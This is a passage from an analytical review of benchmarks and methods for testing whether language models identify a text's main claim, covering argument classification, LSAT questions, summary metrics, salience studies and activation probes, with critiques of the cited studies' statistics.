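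ArgBench also includes the warrant test in which Niven and Kao found that the word "not" helped give away the answers. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, scored 0.91 on this test after seeing examples, but ArgBench apparently uses the original items, which still contain those clues. The model's score fell to 0.55 when the prompt told it to think step by step, which sometimes led it to answer in the wrong format.

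Other tests give the model the conclusion and have it classify which side a sentence is on. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, found that GPT-5.2 matched the human labels for 91.9% of arguments from debate websites (the Args.me collection) and 78.0% of sentences about eight controversial topics (the UKP collection). Because 56% of the UKP sentences are labelled "no argument", a program that always gave that answer would score 56%. The paper compares the 78.0% with a lower baseline, the 33% expected from guessing among "for", "against" and "no argument".

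Pietroń and colleagues trace many of the errors to the structure of arguments. About 6,900 of the misclassified cases contained a contrast word such as "but", and about 1,300 contained a word such as "because" or "therefore". Sentences that the models classified correctly also contain these words, so the counts don't show that the words cause errors. In one example, the speaker says they support the right to bear arms but wants something done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b labelled this "no argument" instead of "against" gun access. Pietroń and colleagues think the model gave too much weight to the opening clause, but that mistake should have led it to answer "for".

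On these sentences, GPT-5.2 mistook neutral statements for arguments more often than the reverse. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tendency in three open-weight models that extracted claims about tasks, datasets and methods from 50 research papers. All three marked more claims per sentence than people did. A majority vote of the models still agreed well with the human labels on whether a sentence contained a claim (a kappa of 0.78; like alpha, kappa measures agreement beyond chance).

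Labeling every claim in a paper correctly would still not identify the main one. A paper has about 32 claims on average under Verma and colleagues' definition, whereas ClaimFlow, a dataset of central claims in papers on language technology, has one to five per paper. A small model trained on the majority-vote labels marked at least one supporting sentence for 62% of ClaimFlow's claims. A person checked 50 of the sentences the model had not marked and found that only 6% were claims under Verma and colleagues' definition. Many of the others were statements such as "we propose", which that definition deliberately excludes but which may well contain a paper's main point.

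More worryingly, one of the three models, Qwen3.6-27B, found 76% of the claims in results and related sections but only 42% of those in abstracts and conclusions, where authors usually state their main findings.

### Main-point questions on the law school exam

Some questions on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, ask directly for a passage's main point. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 questions, mostly from the LSAT and a similar exam for business schools. Of its 1,000 test questions, 3.6% ask for the conclusion or main point, and another 3.2% ask what role a statement plays in the argument. These role questions resemble sentence labelling, except that the reader has the whole argument to consider.

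The wrong options on main-point questions usually have one of the faults in this table, which applies them to the flood passage.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Too narrow | Stanbeck's council should have published the engineer's report. |
| Too broad | Public bodies should be open about their failures. |
| True but subordinate | Engineers can fix a weakness only if they hear of it. |

These options test whether a reader can tell a conclusion from its reasons and state it at the right level of generality. None of them would attract a reader who thinks the passage is about a baker. The passages also contain few distracting details. According to Yu and colleagues, those in ReClor average about 74 words, and every sentence matters. A high score on such questions is therefore good evidence that a model can follow an argument, but weak evidence that it can avoid being distracted by salient details.

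Leading models now get almost all LSAT questions right. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models on the April 2025 exam, which is more recent than their training data. Five got at least 96% of the 77 questions right, and one of these, Kimi K2 Thinking, got them all right. Shuffling the answer options made no significant difference.

Ku gives scores for each section of the exam but not for each type of question. A perfect score implies that the model got every main-point question right, but there can't have been many. At ReClor's rate, about two of the 50 logical reasoning questions would be main-point questions, and most of the four sets in the reading section usually have one as well. If there were six in total, a model that answers only 61% of such questions correctly would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right.

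Ku also used ten older exams, on which GPT-5 missed about six of 633 logical reasoning questions. If main-point questions were as common in these exams as in ReClor, there would be about 23 of them. Even if all six mistakes were on main-point questions, GPT-5 would have got 17 of the 23 right (74%), and it very probably did better. The older exams may have been in the training data, but the leading models scored about the same on the old and new exams.

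Two of the models could also run without writing out their reasoning first. On the older exams, Claude Opus 4's logical reasoning score fell from 97.9% to 94.0% without written reasoning, but its reading comprehension score fell only from 97.8% to 97.5%. Capable models may therefore need little written reasoning to identify a passage's main idea. This evidence is indirect because, as *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (2024) points out, LSAT reading questions also cover stated details, inferences and analogies.

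None of Ku's experiments removed the passages, but Yu and colleagues did something similar in 2020. They trained models on the answer options alone and separated out the questions these models could answer. The best models of the time did well on those questions but hardly better than chance on the rest, while graduate students did about equally well on both groups.

### Writing the conclusion without options

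In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write out the missing parts of arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. In "forward" questions, the model got an argument's premises and the source text and had to state the conclusion. In "backward" questions, it got the conclusion and had to state the premises.

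The models' average F1 ranged from 0.39 to 0.51. All of them did better on premises than on conclusions, by an average of 0.08. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a model can find premises at particular places in the text, but has to combine several of them to reach a conclusion.

The scoring method explains much of why the scores are low. The instructions asked for every conclusion the premises support, but the answer key had only one. If a model lists *n* conclusions and one matches, its precision is 1/*n* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2/(*n* + 1). Models often listed three to six conclusions. Even if the right one were always included, a model would score only 0.50 with three conclusions and 0.29 with six.

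Another problem arose when the answer key combined two points into one conclusion, such as the claim that deception and breaking promises are both wrong. A model that listed these as separate conclusions could score zero because the grader compared each one with the full statement.

Kierans and colleagues then varied the task for five newer models. The table gives some of the changes in F1.

| Change to the task | Results |
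|---|---|
| Say how many premises to list | Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Ask for the single most likely conclusion | GPT-5.1 rose to 0.67, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.20 |
| Explain what counts as an argument | Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.46 to 0.56, Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed |
| Remove the source text | GPT-5.1 rose from 0.54 to 0.68, the Claude models changed little |

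The first and third changes gave the models no information about ethics, so the lower scores must partly reflect uncertainty about what the test required. Some differences between models may be real, though. When all five received the same improved instructions, their mean score rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.73 on conclusions while the others scored between 0.44 and 0.52.

When a model gives one answer and each question has one right conclusion, F1 is the share of questions answered correctly. GPT-5.1 gave the expected conclusion two-thirds of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro one-fifth of the time. Kierans and colleagues attribute Gemini's low score to the single guess, which leaves no room for error, but this doesn't explain why its best guess was so often wrong. Gemini may have chosen conclusions more general than those in the answer key, which they list as a common reason for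 lost points.

They take the results without the source text as a sign that the models were already familiar with these well-known arguments. That is plausible, but the models still had the premises, which sometimes come close to stating the conclusion. In the deontology example, the premises are that people have a right not to be used merely as a means, and that this right forbids using another's body, labour or talents. The conclusion is that one must never use another person's body, labour or talents merely as a means. A model could reach it mostly by rewording the premises.

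The forward questions therefore skip a large part of finding a main claim, because someone has already separated the premises from the rest of the text. For the flood passage, this would mean giving the reader statements C, D and E and leaving out the baker. A test of whether a model can find the claim itself should provide only the passage.

### How far to trust the graders

Grading written answers also introduces errors. Kierans and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decide whether an answer matched the key. Its agreement with a human rater had a kappa of about 0.52. If half of the comparisons were true matches, the two would agree on about 76% of them. They chose this grader after testing it on answers from two other models, so it may be less accurate on different styles of writing. It also graded its own answers in the follow-up experiments. Another language model produced the key,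 which people reviewed, and no people took the test, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

Ajjour and colleagues avoided using language models as graders and scored written answers with BertScore, which measures how similar an answer is in meaning to a reference text. BertScore barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones. On a task that required counterarguments, Mistral 22B and Phi-3.5 had similar BertScores (0.83 and 0.79), but people rated the quality of their arguments 3.5 and 2.3 out of 5.

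Agreement between human graders can also overstate their reliability. Two people rated how faithful Pirozelli and colleagues' diagrams were to the textbook arguments, on a scale from 1 to 3, and gave the same rating 88% of the time. The average rating was 2.92. If every rating below 3 was a 2, then 92% of ratings were 3s, and two people assigning ratings at random in those proportions would agree about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²).

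A benchmark's labels can be wrong too. Pietroń and colleagues had someone recheck 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original labels. This person sided with the model on 87 of them, and correcting those labels would raise the model's accuracy on the topic from about 78% to 82%. Pietroń and colleagues did not recheck the sentences on which the model and the labels agreed, where correcting any mistakes would lower the model's accuracy.

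Annotators also tend to agree less as a task becomes more demanding. Verma and colleagues' annotators agreed well on whether a sentence contained a claim (alpha of 0.80), but much less on which relation the claim asserted between the things it mentioned (0.46), even with a list of relations to choose from.

A diagram could make main claims easier to grade. The grader would decide which statement in the diagram an answer matches, or whether the answer is too broad or too narrow, and two people would do the same for a sample of answers. For the flood passage, this would distinguish a model that answered with B, and nearly had the claim, from one that answered with the baker. A grader that only compared answers with A would give both zero.

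## What summaries reveal about a model's priorities

A request for a summary gives a model less help than a question about a text's main claim, which implies that there is one to find. The model has to select what to include in the summary, and its selections are evidence of what it treats as important. This evidence is better when the summary has to be short.

### Fifty-six words and ten

The flood passage is 120 words long. Here is a summary of it in 56:

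> During a flood at Stanbeck, the baker Joan Pettit delivered a wedding cake by canoe, and a photograph of her became famous. A sluice gate above the town jammed that night but came free. The council told nobody, though towns should publish near-failures. Two years later a similar gate jammed at Oxley and forty houses flooded.

The summary includes the main claim along with almost everything else, and nothing in it suggests that the claim is more important than the cake. A program that copied sentences at random could do as well. Only one of the passage's seven sentences states the claim, so four sentences chosen at random would include it 57% of the time, and one would include it 14% of the time.

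Ten words leave room for only one of these:

- Towns should publish near-failures of flood defences so others learn.
- Baker paddles wedding cake through flooded Stanbeck in borrowed canoe.

A model whose short summary is about the baker has put a salient detail ahead of the main claim, even if its longer summary included both. Length-controlled summarisation means asking for summaries of the same text at several lengths and checking what remains in the shorter ones.

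The method assumes that models keep to the length limit and work from the text. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that very short summaries of scientific papers varied greatly in length and sometimes repeated memorised training text. Test designers should therefore count the words and use texts the models have not seen in training.

### Shared words and shared content

The usual automatic score for summaries, ROUGE, counts the words or short phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Suppose the person wrote, "A baker delivered a wedding cake by canoe during a flood at Stanbeck. Towns should publish near-failures of their flood defences." A model that reproduces only the sentence about the baker matches 13 of the 21 words (62%). A model that reproduces only the main claim matches 8 (38%), and one that states the claim entirely in other words matches none. Adding "not"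 after "should" would reverse the claim but barely change the score.

Real summaries show the same weakness. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared models' summaries of 150 novels with Wikipedia's plot summaries. On BLEU, a similar measure that runs from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4's summaries scored 4.6. Human summaries of two different novels score 1.2 against each other, so BLEU barely distinguishes GPT-5.4's summary of the right book from a summary of the wrong one.

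The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, compares content instead of words. Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026), in *The Sum of All Summaries*, describe how it works. Several people summarise the same text, and each unit of content gets a weight equal to the number of summaries that include it. Five people might produce these weights for the flood passage:

| Unit of content | Weight |
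|---|---|
| Towns should publish near-failures | 5 |
| A gate jammed at Stanbeck and came free | 4 |
| The council told nobody | 3 |
| A similar gate failed at Oxley | 3 |
| A baker delivered a cake by canoe | 2 |

A summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for that number of units. The ten-word summary about towns scores 5/5 and the one about the baker scores 2/5. A summary that mentioned only the baker and Oxley would score (2 + 3)/(5 + 4), or 0.56.

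These weights measure how often people mention something, which may not reflect its role in the argument. If all five people had begun with the baker to add some colour, she would get the same weight as the main claim. Giving the people a ten-word limit too would make this less likely.

### From 200 words down to 10

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of summaries to work out what 13 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, prioritize. The source texts were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts.

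1. Each model summarised every text in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length.
2. GPT-4o read a sample of the summaries and wrote questions that they answered and that most texts of the same kind would also answer, such as "What is the main outcome or effect observed?" Merging questions with the same meaning left between 10 and 21 for each kind of text.
3. Another model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into small claims.
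4. A checking program decided which of these claims each summary entailed, meaning that the claim must be true if the summary is.

The answerability of question *t* from summary *s* is then

*f*(*t*, *s*) = (number of claims in *A* that *s* entails) / (number of claims in *A*)

where *A* is the set of claims in the reference answer. Suppose the question is what the writer of the flood passage recommends, and the reference answer contains two claims, that towns should publish near-failures and that they should do so as readily as they report floods. The ten-word summary about towns entails only the claim about publishing, so it scores 0.5. The one about the baker scores 0.

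A question counts as a high priority if it stays answerable as the summaries get shorter. Even ten-word summaries of clinical trials usually included the study's focus and the condition it treated, but the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more.

The score is biased against questions with long answers. Reference answers averaged 6.5 claims for trials and 29.6 for meetings, far more than ten words can convey. A very short summary could therefore state the main finding and still get a low score on the question about it.

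The models chose content fairly consistently from one run to the next. Agreement beyond chance on which individual claims to include was about 0.80 for trials and 0.75 for the other texts. Each model's overall priorities also hardly changed between runs, with an average correlation of 0.98, but this is weaker evidence because summaries made of randomly chosen text reached 0.92. The priorities are averages over about a hundred texts or more, and averaging removes most of the variation.

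### Asking models what matters

Trienes and colleagues also had the models rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated with the priorities in the models' own summaries at only 0.33 on average, and at 0.56 for the best model, GPT-4o-mini.

Part of the mismatch comes from the ratings, which correlated at only 0.45 on average between runs. This instability limits how strongly they can correlate with any other measure, and the ceiling here is about √(0.45 × 0.98), or 0.66. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were steadier (0.73), which puts its ceiling at about 0.85, so instability doesn't explain all of its mismatch. As with other self-reports, a model's list of what matters is a poor substitute for observing what it does.

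Ai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models. They split texts into clauses and asked GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 for the clauses that best described each text. The two models' choices agreed with an F1 of 0.46. When the models were instead asked to find the clauses that contributed to a given human summary, the F1 between them rose to 0.72.

But matching clauses to a summary is an easier task, because a person has already decided what matters. The direct question also didn't specify how many clauses to choose, and GPT-5.6 chose few. Of the clauses it chose, 74% were used in at least one of five human summaries, but it found only 16% of all the clauses those summaries used. It may have judged importance quite well and stopped early, so a fairer test would fix the number of clauses.

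### When the human raters disagree

Eighteen experts, including physicians for the clinical trials, rated the same questions. Agreement between the models' summaries and the experts' ratings averaged 0.24, and Trienes and colleagues conclude that models' priorities align only weakly with people's. But the experts often disagreed with one another.

| Kind of text | Two experts | Highest possible for a model | Models' summaries and an expert | Random text and an expert |
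|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Computational linguistics | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.11 |

The ranges cover the models that the paper reports separately, four for meetings and six for the rest. They are mostly higher than the published averages, which probably include simple baselines such as random text. The "highest possible" column is the square root of the agreement between two experts. This is roughly how well a model would correlate with a single expert if it captured everything the experts had in common and nothing else.

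For three of the four kinds of text, the models' summaries matched an expert about as well as another expert did, or better. The models clearly fell short only on the clinical trials, which only three physicians rated. The correlation of 0.24 is therefore far below 1 partly because the human raters agreed little with one another.

For trials and computational linguistics, randomly chosen text did about as well as the models, so the comparison shows almost nothing about how well the models select content. The results for meetings are the best evidence that they select well, because there the experts agreed and the models came close to them, while random text did not.

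The comparison has two other weaknesses. It uses the 200-word summaries because they matched the experts best on average, but clinical abstracts average only 290 words, so the models had to leave out very little. Also, the experts rated how important each topic seemed, and they might choose differently when writing a summary.

The individual mismatches are more informative than the averages. On a scale from 1 to 5, implications and recommendations had a weight of 4.6 in the models' summaries of trials, but the physicians rated them 2.0. One physician wrote that drawing implications was the reader's job. Statistically significant results had a weight of 2.5, while the physicians rated them 5.0. In the astrophysics summaries, a study's broader context had a weight of 4.6 and its main findings 3.5, while the experts rated these 2.4 and 4.8.

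### Evidence from newer models

*What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the Pyramid idea to a model's own summaries. Seven models summarised news articles and conversations at ten lengths, from 10 to 100 words, and the paper measured a word's importance as the share of the ten summaries that contained it. The importance scores were similar across models but differed sharply from those of older methods, such as counting how often a word occurs in the text.

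Names and central concepts persisted most. This is hard to interpret as a test of main claims, because "Stanbeck" could appear in all ten summaries whether they were about flood defences or a baker.

In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared models with ordinary readers, using 120 web pages on which at least twelve people had highlighted passages for their own use. Each model ranked the sentences and kept the top fifth. GPT-5.4 kept 38% of the sentences that readers highlighted most and 20% of other sentences with a similar position and length.

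Averaged over pages, the advantage was 19.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 21.3 for Claude Opus 5. A single reader, compared with the other readers in the same way, scored 18.2 points, so the models predicted the group's highlights about as well as one of its members did. A word-counting method from 1958 scored 8.8. How the prompt described the task could change the models' result by a factor of two.

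Nakayashiki and Watanabe, who work for Glasp, point out that this seems to contradict Trienes and colleagues, but don't resolve the conflict. It may be smaller than it looks, because the older models often agreed with an expert about as well as experts agreed with one another. Neither result shows that models find main claims. People highlight what they want to keep, and in the flood passage that might well be the sentence about the canoe.

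### Beginnings and endings

Position is a useful shortcut for summarisers too, especially with news articles, which put the main facts at the top. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite an older news summariser that scored 40.1 on ROUGE using only sentence positions, while the full system, which also used the sentences' text, scored 41.3.

In their own data, comparing sentences with a similar position and length almost removed this effect. Keeping the opening fifth of each page appeared to favour highlighted sentences by 9.7 points before this adjustment and by 0.3 points after it. Adjusting for position alone was not enough. In simulated data with no real preference for highlighted sentences, it still led to false positives 20% to 36% of the time, when the rate should have been about 2.5%.

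Another approach relates the quality of a summary to where the important content appears in the source. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, matched each human summary to the source sentences it most resembled and averaged those sentences' positions. They then checked whether the quality of models' summaries changed with that average position.

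*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) applied this approach to long legal opinions. Eight small open-weight models covered the important arguments slightly less well when those arguments came later, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.37, not all statistically significant. On forty computer graphics papers, the models' coverage showed no consistent pattern. The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of a document. A single correlation can easily miss this U-shaped pattern because the two ends cancel out.

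Models' summaries of novels give more weight to the end than human summaries do. Hicke and colleagues matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. The average match was 54% of the way through the book for human summaries and 57% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small, but many models' summaries had a noticeable spike in matches at the very end. The bias towards the end was stronger when models had the full text than when they worked from memory with only the title, so it seems to arise from how they process the text.

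The models may still have chosen well, since an ending may deserve the attention. A test-maker could test for position bias directly by placing the main claim at the beginning, middle or end of otherwise identical long texts and checking whether it still appears in the ten-word summary.

### Three ways for a summary to go wrong

A bad summary may say something false, report something true but minor, or state the main claim too broadly. A grader can tell these faults apart by checking whether the text supports the summary and whether the summary implies the main claim.

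| Summary of the flood passage | Does the passage support it? | Does it imply the main claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Good: Towns should publish near-failures of their flood defences. | Yes | Yes |
| False: Stanbeck's council published the engineer's report. | No | No |
| Minor: A baker delivered a wedding cake by canoe. | Yes | No |
| Too broad: Every public body should publish all its near-failures. | No | Yes |

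A benchmark needs both a check for false statements and a check for missing content, such as answerability. With only the first, it would pass the summary about the baker. With only the second, it would pass the one about every public body, because whatever applies to all public bodies applies to towns and their flood defences.

### True statements about the wrong things

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) separated false statements from poor choices about what to include in summaries of whole books. The researchers hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 novels published in 2023 or 2024, too recently for the models to have memorised much about them. The readers checked 3,158 claims from summaries by five models and commented on each summary as a whole.

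Claude 3 Opus was the most accurate, with 91% of its claims faithful to the book, but readers complained of important omissions in 52% of its summaries. For the other models, between 70% and 80% of claims were faithful, and readers complained of omissions in 65% to 85% of summaries. Readers also complained that between 19% and 46% of summaries overemphasised something. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the ending.

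The readers volunteered these comments, so the percentages may miss problems that nobody mentioned. The study also has no human summaries for comparison, and a demanding reader might object to an omission in any 600-word account of a novel. Some models summarised the book in short chunks and then merged the results, so they never processed the whole book at once.

The most general claims were hard to check. One reader could tell immediately whether a book dealt with the scars of colonialism but struggled to find a quotation to prove it, because the theme was implicit. The best automatic checker, Claude 3 Opus given the entire book, had an F1 of only 0.58 at spotting false claims. A text's main claim is usually this general, so checking it requires knowing the whole text.

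Newer models leave out less than older ones. In the study by Hicke and colleagues, the human summaries omitted 22% of a novel's chapters, compared with 17% for GPT-5.4's and 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But a summary can mention a chapter only for a trivial event, so a mention doesn't show that the summary covers what is important in the chapter.

The legal opinions Elaraby and Litman studied are closer to argumentative texts. Only 8% of the sentences in an average opinion state an issue, a reason or a conclusion, but such sentences make up two-thirds of the experts' summaries. One language model split the important arguments into small facts, and another marked each fact as present, missing or misrepresented in a summary.

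On 100 of these opinions, the eight models left out between 36% and 56% of the facts and misrepresented only 2% to 5%. The experts' summaries covered 99%, but the list of important arguments apparently came from those same summaries, so this figure is mainly evidence that the scoring works. For the graphics papers, the best model covered 80% of the facts, compared with 84% for the human summaries.

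The models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, even when Elaraby and Litman took position and length into account. A test that asked only for the court's ruling would therefore make these models look better than one that also asked for the reasoning. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so current models probably omit less, but length may still cause difficulty. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries of scientific papers were more informative than models' summaries, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 for the longest.

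### The right claim, made too broad

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a result such as "60% of the patients in the trial felt less pain on the drug."

- A generic statement drops the number: "Patients feel less pain on the drug."
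- A present-tense statement extends the result beyond the trial: "60% of patients feel less pain on the drug."
- An action-guiding statement turns it into advice: "Doctors should offer patients the drug."

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The summary count rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect.

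They also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher for the models, but this comparison included only GPT models and DeepSeek. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

The criteria are strict, since changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as broadening a result. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether statements went beyond the original, not whether the broader statements were justified. This standard is right for a summary, but it puts a harmless change of tense in the same category as unsupported medical advice.

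The breadth of a claim can also vary within a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. An answer key should therefore specify which part of the paper it follows. Using a model to grade breadth is also risky, because models in *Generics in science communication* (2026) rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, higher than laypeople and experts did.

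A model that broadens a result has usually found the right claim, unlike one that writes about the baker. But ten words leave little room for the qualifications that keep a claim accurate. A test-maker could use a ten-word summary to see which claim a model chooses, then ask for the same claim in 40 words to see whether it restores the limits.

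## Reading a model's internal states

A model could identify a passage's main claim while processing the passage or only after being asked for a summary. The summary doesn't show which happened, but researchers with access to the model's internal states can try to find out.

A language model represents each token of a text (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation, which it revises in a series of layers. Most models process text from left to right, so the activations for a passage can't depend on a question that comes after it. If the activations for the flood passage already show that the writer wants towns to publish near-failures, the model extracted this before it had any particular reason to look for a main claim.

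### Training a probe

The usual tool for finding such information is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. Imagine a researcher with several hundred short passages, half in favour of publishing near-failures and half against. She runs each one through the model, saves the activation of its last word and labels it with the side the passage takes. A linear probe then calculates

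score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

where *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the numbers in the activation. If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the passage favours publishing. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit the labels, and leaves the language model as it was. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on passages she kept out of the training.

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model has learned. Many early probes predicted a word's part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe can label "walk" correctly just by learning that the word is a verb, without using anything the model encodes about the word's role in the sentence.

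Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking a probe by training it again on random labels. The researcher gives each word a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to learn them by itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy.

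Low selectivity doesn't always mean that a probe is bad. One method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) correctly predicted about 94% of real part-of-speech labels and 74% of labels assigned to words at random. This made it look like the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Each random label depends only on the word's identity, which the activation encodes, so the probe's accuracy on random labels may not be due entirely to what the probe itself learned.

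*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, so memorising the labels is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule makes the message longer, even if it becomes accurate.

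Probes of whole passages need a different control. A probe can memorise a word's random label and apply it when the word recurs in a new sentence, but every passage in the test is new. If each passage had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on the test, so every probe would look highly selective. A more useful control would give one random label to every passage about the baker and another to every passage about the pony. A probe that learns these labels easily could also use the details to predict the main claim, unless each set of details appears equally often with each claim, as in the crossed texts.

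### Attention weights

Attention weights can look like a more direct record of what a model treated as important. In each layer, the model updates a word's activation with a weighted sum of vectors computed from the activations of that word and the ones before it, and the weights add up to 1. If "canoe" gets a large weight, one might suspect that the model represents the passage as being about the canoe.

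The size of a word's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as its attention weight. If "canoe" has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.08, while "publish" with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. After a few layers, each activation also contains information from earlier words, so attention to the full stop at the end of a sentence may draw on the whole sentence. A large model calculates hundreds or thousands of separate sets of weights for the same text, and it is unclear which should count.

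Even a large contribution doesn't show that the model accepted what it attended to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a sum came to 491, then used a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model attended to both numbers, though more to its own, and reported 491. Similarly, a model might attend to the baker to rule her out as the main argument.

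### Stories and sermons

McGovern and colleagues compared what probes could find in a model's activations with the model's answers to a prompt. One task was the ranking version of ARN, built from 872 stories. For each story, some candidates illustrated the same proverb and others didn't, and a good ranking put the matching ones first.

The other task used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert had marked phrases that parallel each other, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". The task was to take one phrase and rank those parallel to it above other phrases from the same sermon.

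For the probes, McGovern and colleagues averaged the activations over each story or phrase, combined the averages for each pair, and trained a small network to score matching pairs higher than the others. For the prompts, they gave a model 20 candidates in random order and had it score each from 0 to 10.

The main measure is mean average precision (MAP). Each right candidate in a ranking gets a score, which is the share of right candidates among those ranked at or above it. The average of these scores is the ranking's average precision. If the right candidates come first and fourth, the scores are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. MAP is the mean of the average precision over all rankings. The "pairs" columns show how often a model scored a right candidate above a wrong one.

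| Method | Stories, MAP | Stories, pairs | Sermons, MAP | Sermons, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, probe | 0.35 | | 0.93 | |
| Llama 1B, prompt | 0.35 | 49% | 0.18 | 47% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 0.35 | 45% | 0.17 | 48% |
| GPT-5.2, prompt | 0.82 | 89% | 0.90 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt | 0.82 | 89% | 0.91 | 96% |

The paper gives no chance level for MAP, but it is possible to calculate one. For a random order of *n* candidates, *R* of them right, the expected average precision is

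[*H* + (*R* − 1)(*n* − *H*)/(*n* − 1)] / *n*

where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. With 20 candidates, *H* is about 3.60, so chance is 0.35 if five candidates are right and 0.18 if only one is. The prompted Llama models scored almost exactly 0.35 on stories and 0.18 on sermons. The paper states the numbers of right and wrong stories only as "X" and "Y", so five is a guess, but the chance level for pairs is 50% in any case. Both Llama models were slightly below it on both tasks, so they were probably guessing.

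This undermines one of the paper's conclusions. McGovern and colleagues argue that Llama encodes the parallels between stories only weakly, and that the agreement between probe and prompt supports probing as a method. But if the probe's pools had the same mix of stories, the probe was at chance too, and its agreement with the prompt is not evidence that probing works. The probe's result also hardly varied between layers (0.33 to 0.35), although a story's message should be harder to find in the early layers, which mostly represent individual words.

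A failed probe does not show that the message is missing. Averaging over all the words of a story may obscure it, and a model with one billion parameters may not work out a moral unless prompted to. The failure is also not evidence about GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, whose developers don't give outside researchers access to their activations.

### A probe that may have measured distance

On the sermons, the probe scored 0.93 and the prompt 0.18, which could mean that Llama's activations contain much more information than its answers show. But the probe could also have succeeded by detecting how close together two phrases were. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, while the wrong candidates could come from anywhere else in the same sermon. Neighbouring phrases also share most of their context, which tends to make their activations similar. A program given only the distance between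 two phrases scored 0.9843, and adding the activations raised the score only to 0.9845.

McGovern and colleagues report this and conclude that nearness dominates. Yet they also conclude that Llama encodes rhetorical structure but cannot use it when prompted. The prompts listed the candidates in random order, which removed the distances. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 could therefore simply mean that the probe had a clue the prompted model lacked. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 without that clue, so wording is enough to match most of the phrases. The researchers could test whether Llama's activations also reflect the wording by choosing wrong candidates that are as close to the given phrase as the right ones.

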